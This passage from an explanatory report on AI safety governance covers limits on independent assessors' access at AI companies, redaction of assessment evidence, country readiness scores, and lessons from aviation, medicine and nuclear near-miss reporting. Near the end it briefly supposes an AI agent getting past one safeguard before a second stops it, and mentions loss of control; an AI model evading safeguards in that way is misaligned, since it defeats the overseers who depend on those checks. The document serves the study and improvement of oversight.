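Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Talking to employees matters because they may mention problems that an assessor would not have known to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships,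 and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

The terms include some protection against a company hiding bad results. Apollo Research says OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and decides whether they get more access than they started with.

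METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed result from Anthropic, shows how much redaction can matter. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern because publishing a faster way to build AI could itself increase risk. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

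Assessors with good access can establish that a company ran the tests it describes, that its monitors cover the systems they should, and that its conclusions follow from its records. They can't be sure they have seen every relevant record. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners bank regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers to demand documents, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

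### Rules and readiness scores

Laws and codes have the same measurement problem as technical safeguards. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument. Some have no measurement tools, and others are measured only by inputs such as money spent or training courses held. The panel warns that governance without effective measurement may become symbolic.

Qiao and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to compare countries, assessing 24 of them on 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. Each indicator gets one of five grades, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for setting and updating standards, but only about a quarter did for reporting incidents and sharing near misses,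 and about a fifth for controls on how companies deploy AI.

The scores measure readiness, meaning what a country has in place. To get the second-highest grade for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling at least one incident since 2024. A country that handled one incident and missed many others could qualify. Qiao and colleagues don't treat adopting a rule as proof that anyone has implemented it, and they don't rank the countries. They also warn that a missing document may only mean that a government didn't publish it.

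Readiness and effectiveness can differ, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index rated the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both then had high death rates from COVID-19. A 2023 study that adjusted for countries' age profiles and unrecorded deaths found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States remained an exception. Data on deaths were needed to show that the index was informative. AI readiness scores have not yet had a comparable test.

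### What aviation and medicine do differently

Airlines and health services can link a safety measure to what happened afterwards. In the late 1990s, American regulators, airlines and manufacturers set up a joint team to study accidents and choose fixes. It aimed to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and by 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%. Other changes probably contributed, but people could measure whether flying had become safer because investigators examined every crash and airlines counted every flight.

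A British limit on paracetamol sales resembles a limit on access to AI. In 1998 the government restricted how many tablets a shop could sell in one pack, to make impulsive overdoses less deadly. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated that England and Wales had 43% fewer paracetamol deaths over the next 11 years than the earlier trend predicted, or about 765 fewer. The rule helped even though people could still get around it by buying several packs from different shops.

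The same approach could work for common AI harms. Banks could introduce a new check on suspicious payments for randomly chosen branches or groups of customers, then compare how much money customers with and without the check lost to impersonation. Platforms could test labels the same way. The Delphi panel estimated that practical measures would nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities, but without such comparisons even that estimate is only a forecast.

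Nobody can wait for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control to find out whether safeguards work. Serious reactor accidents are very rare, so nuclear regulators study near misses and estimate how close each one came to disaster. AI companies could also report near misses, such as when an agent gets past one safeguard and a second one stops it. Regulators could then see which safeguards fail most often and whether a single event tends to defeat several at once.
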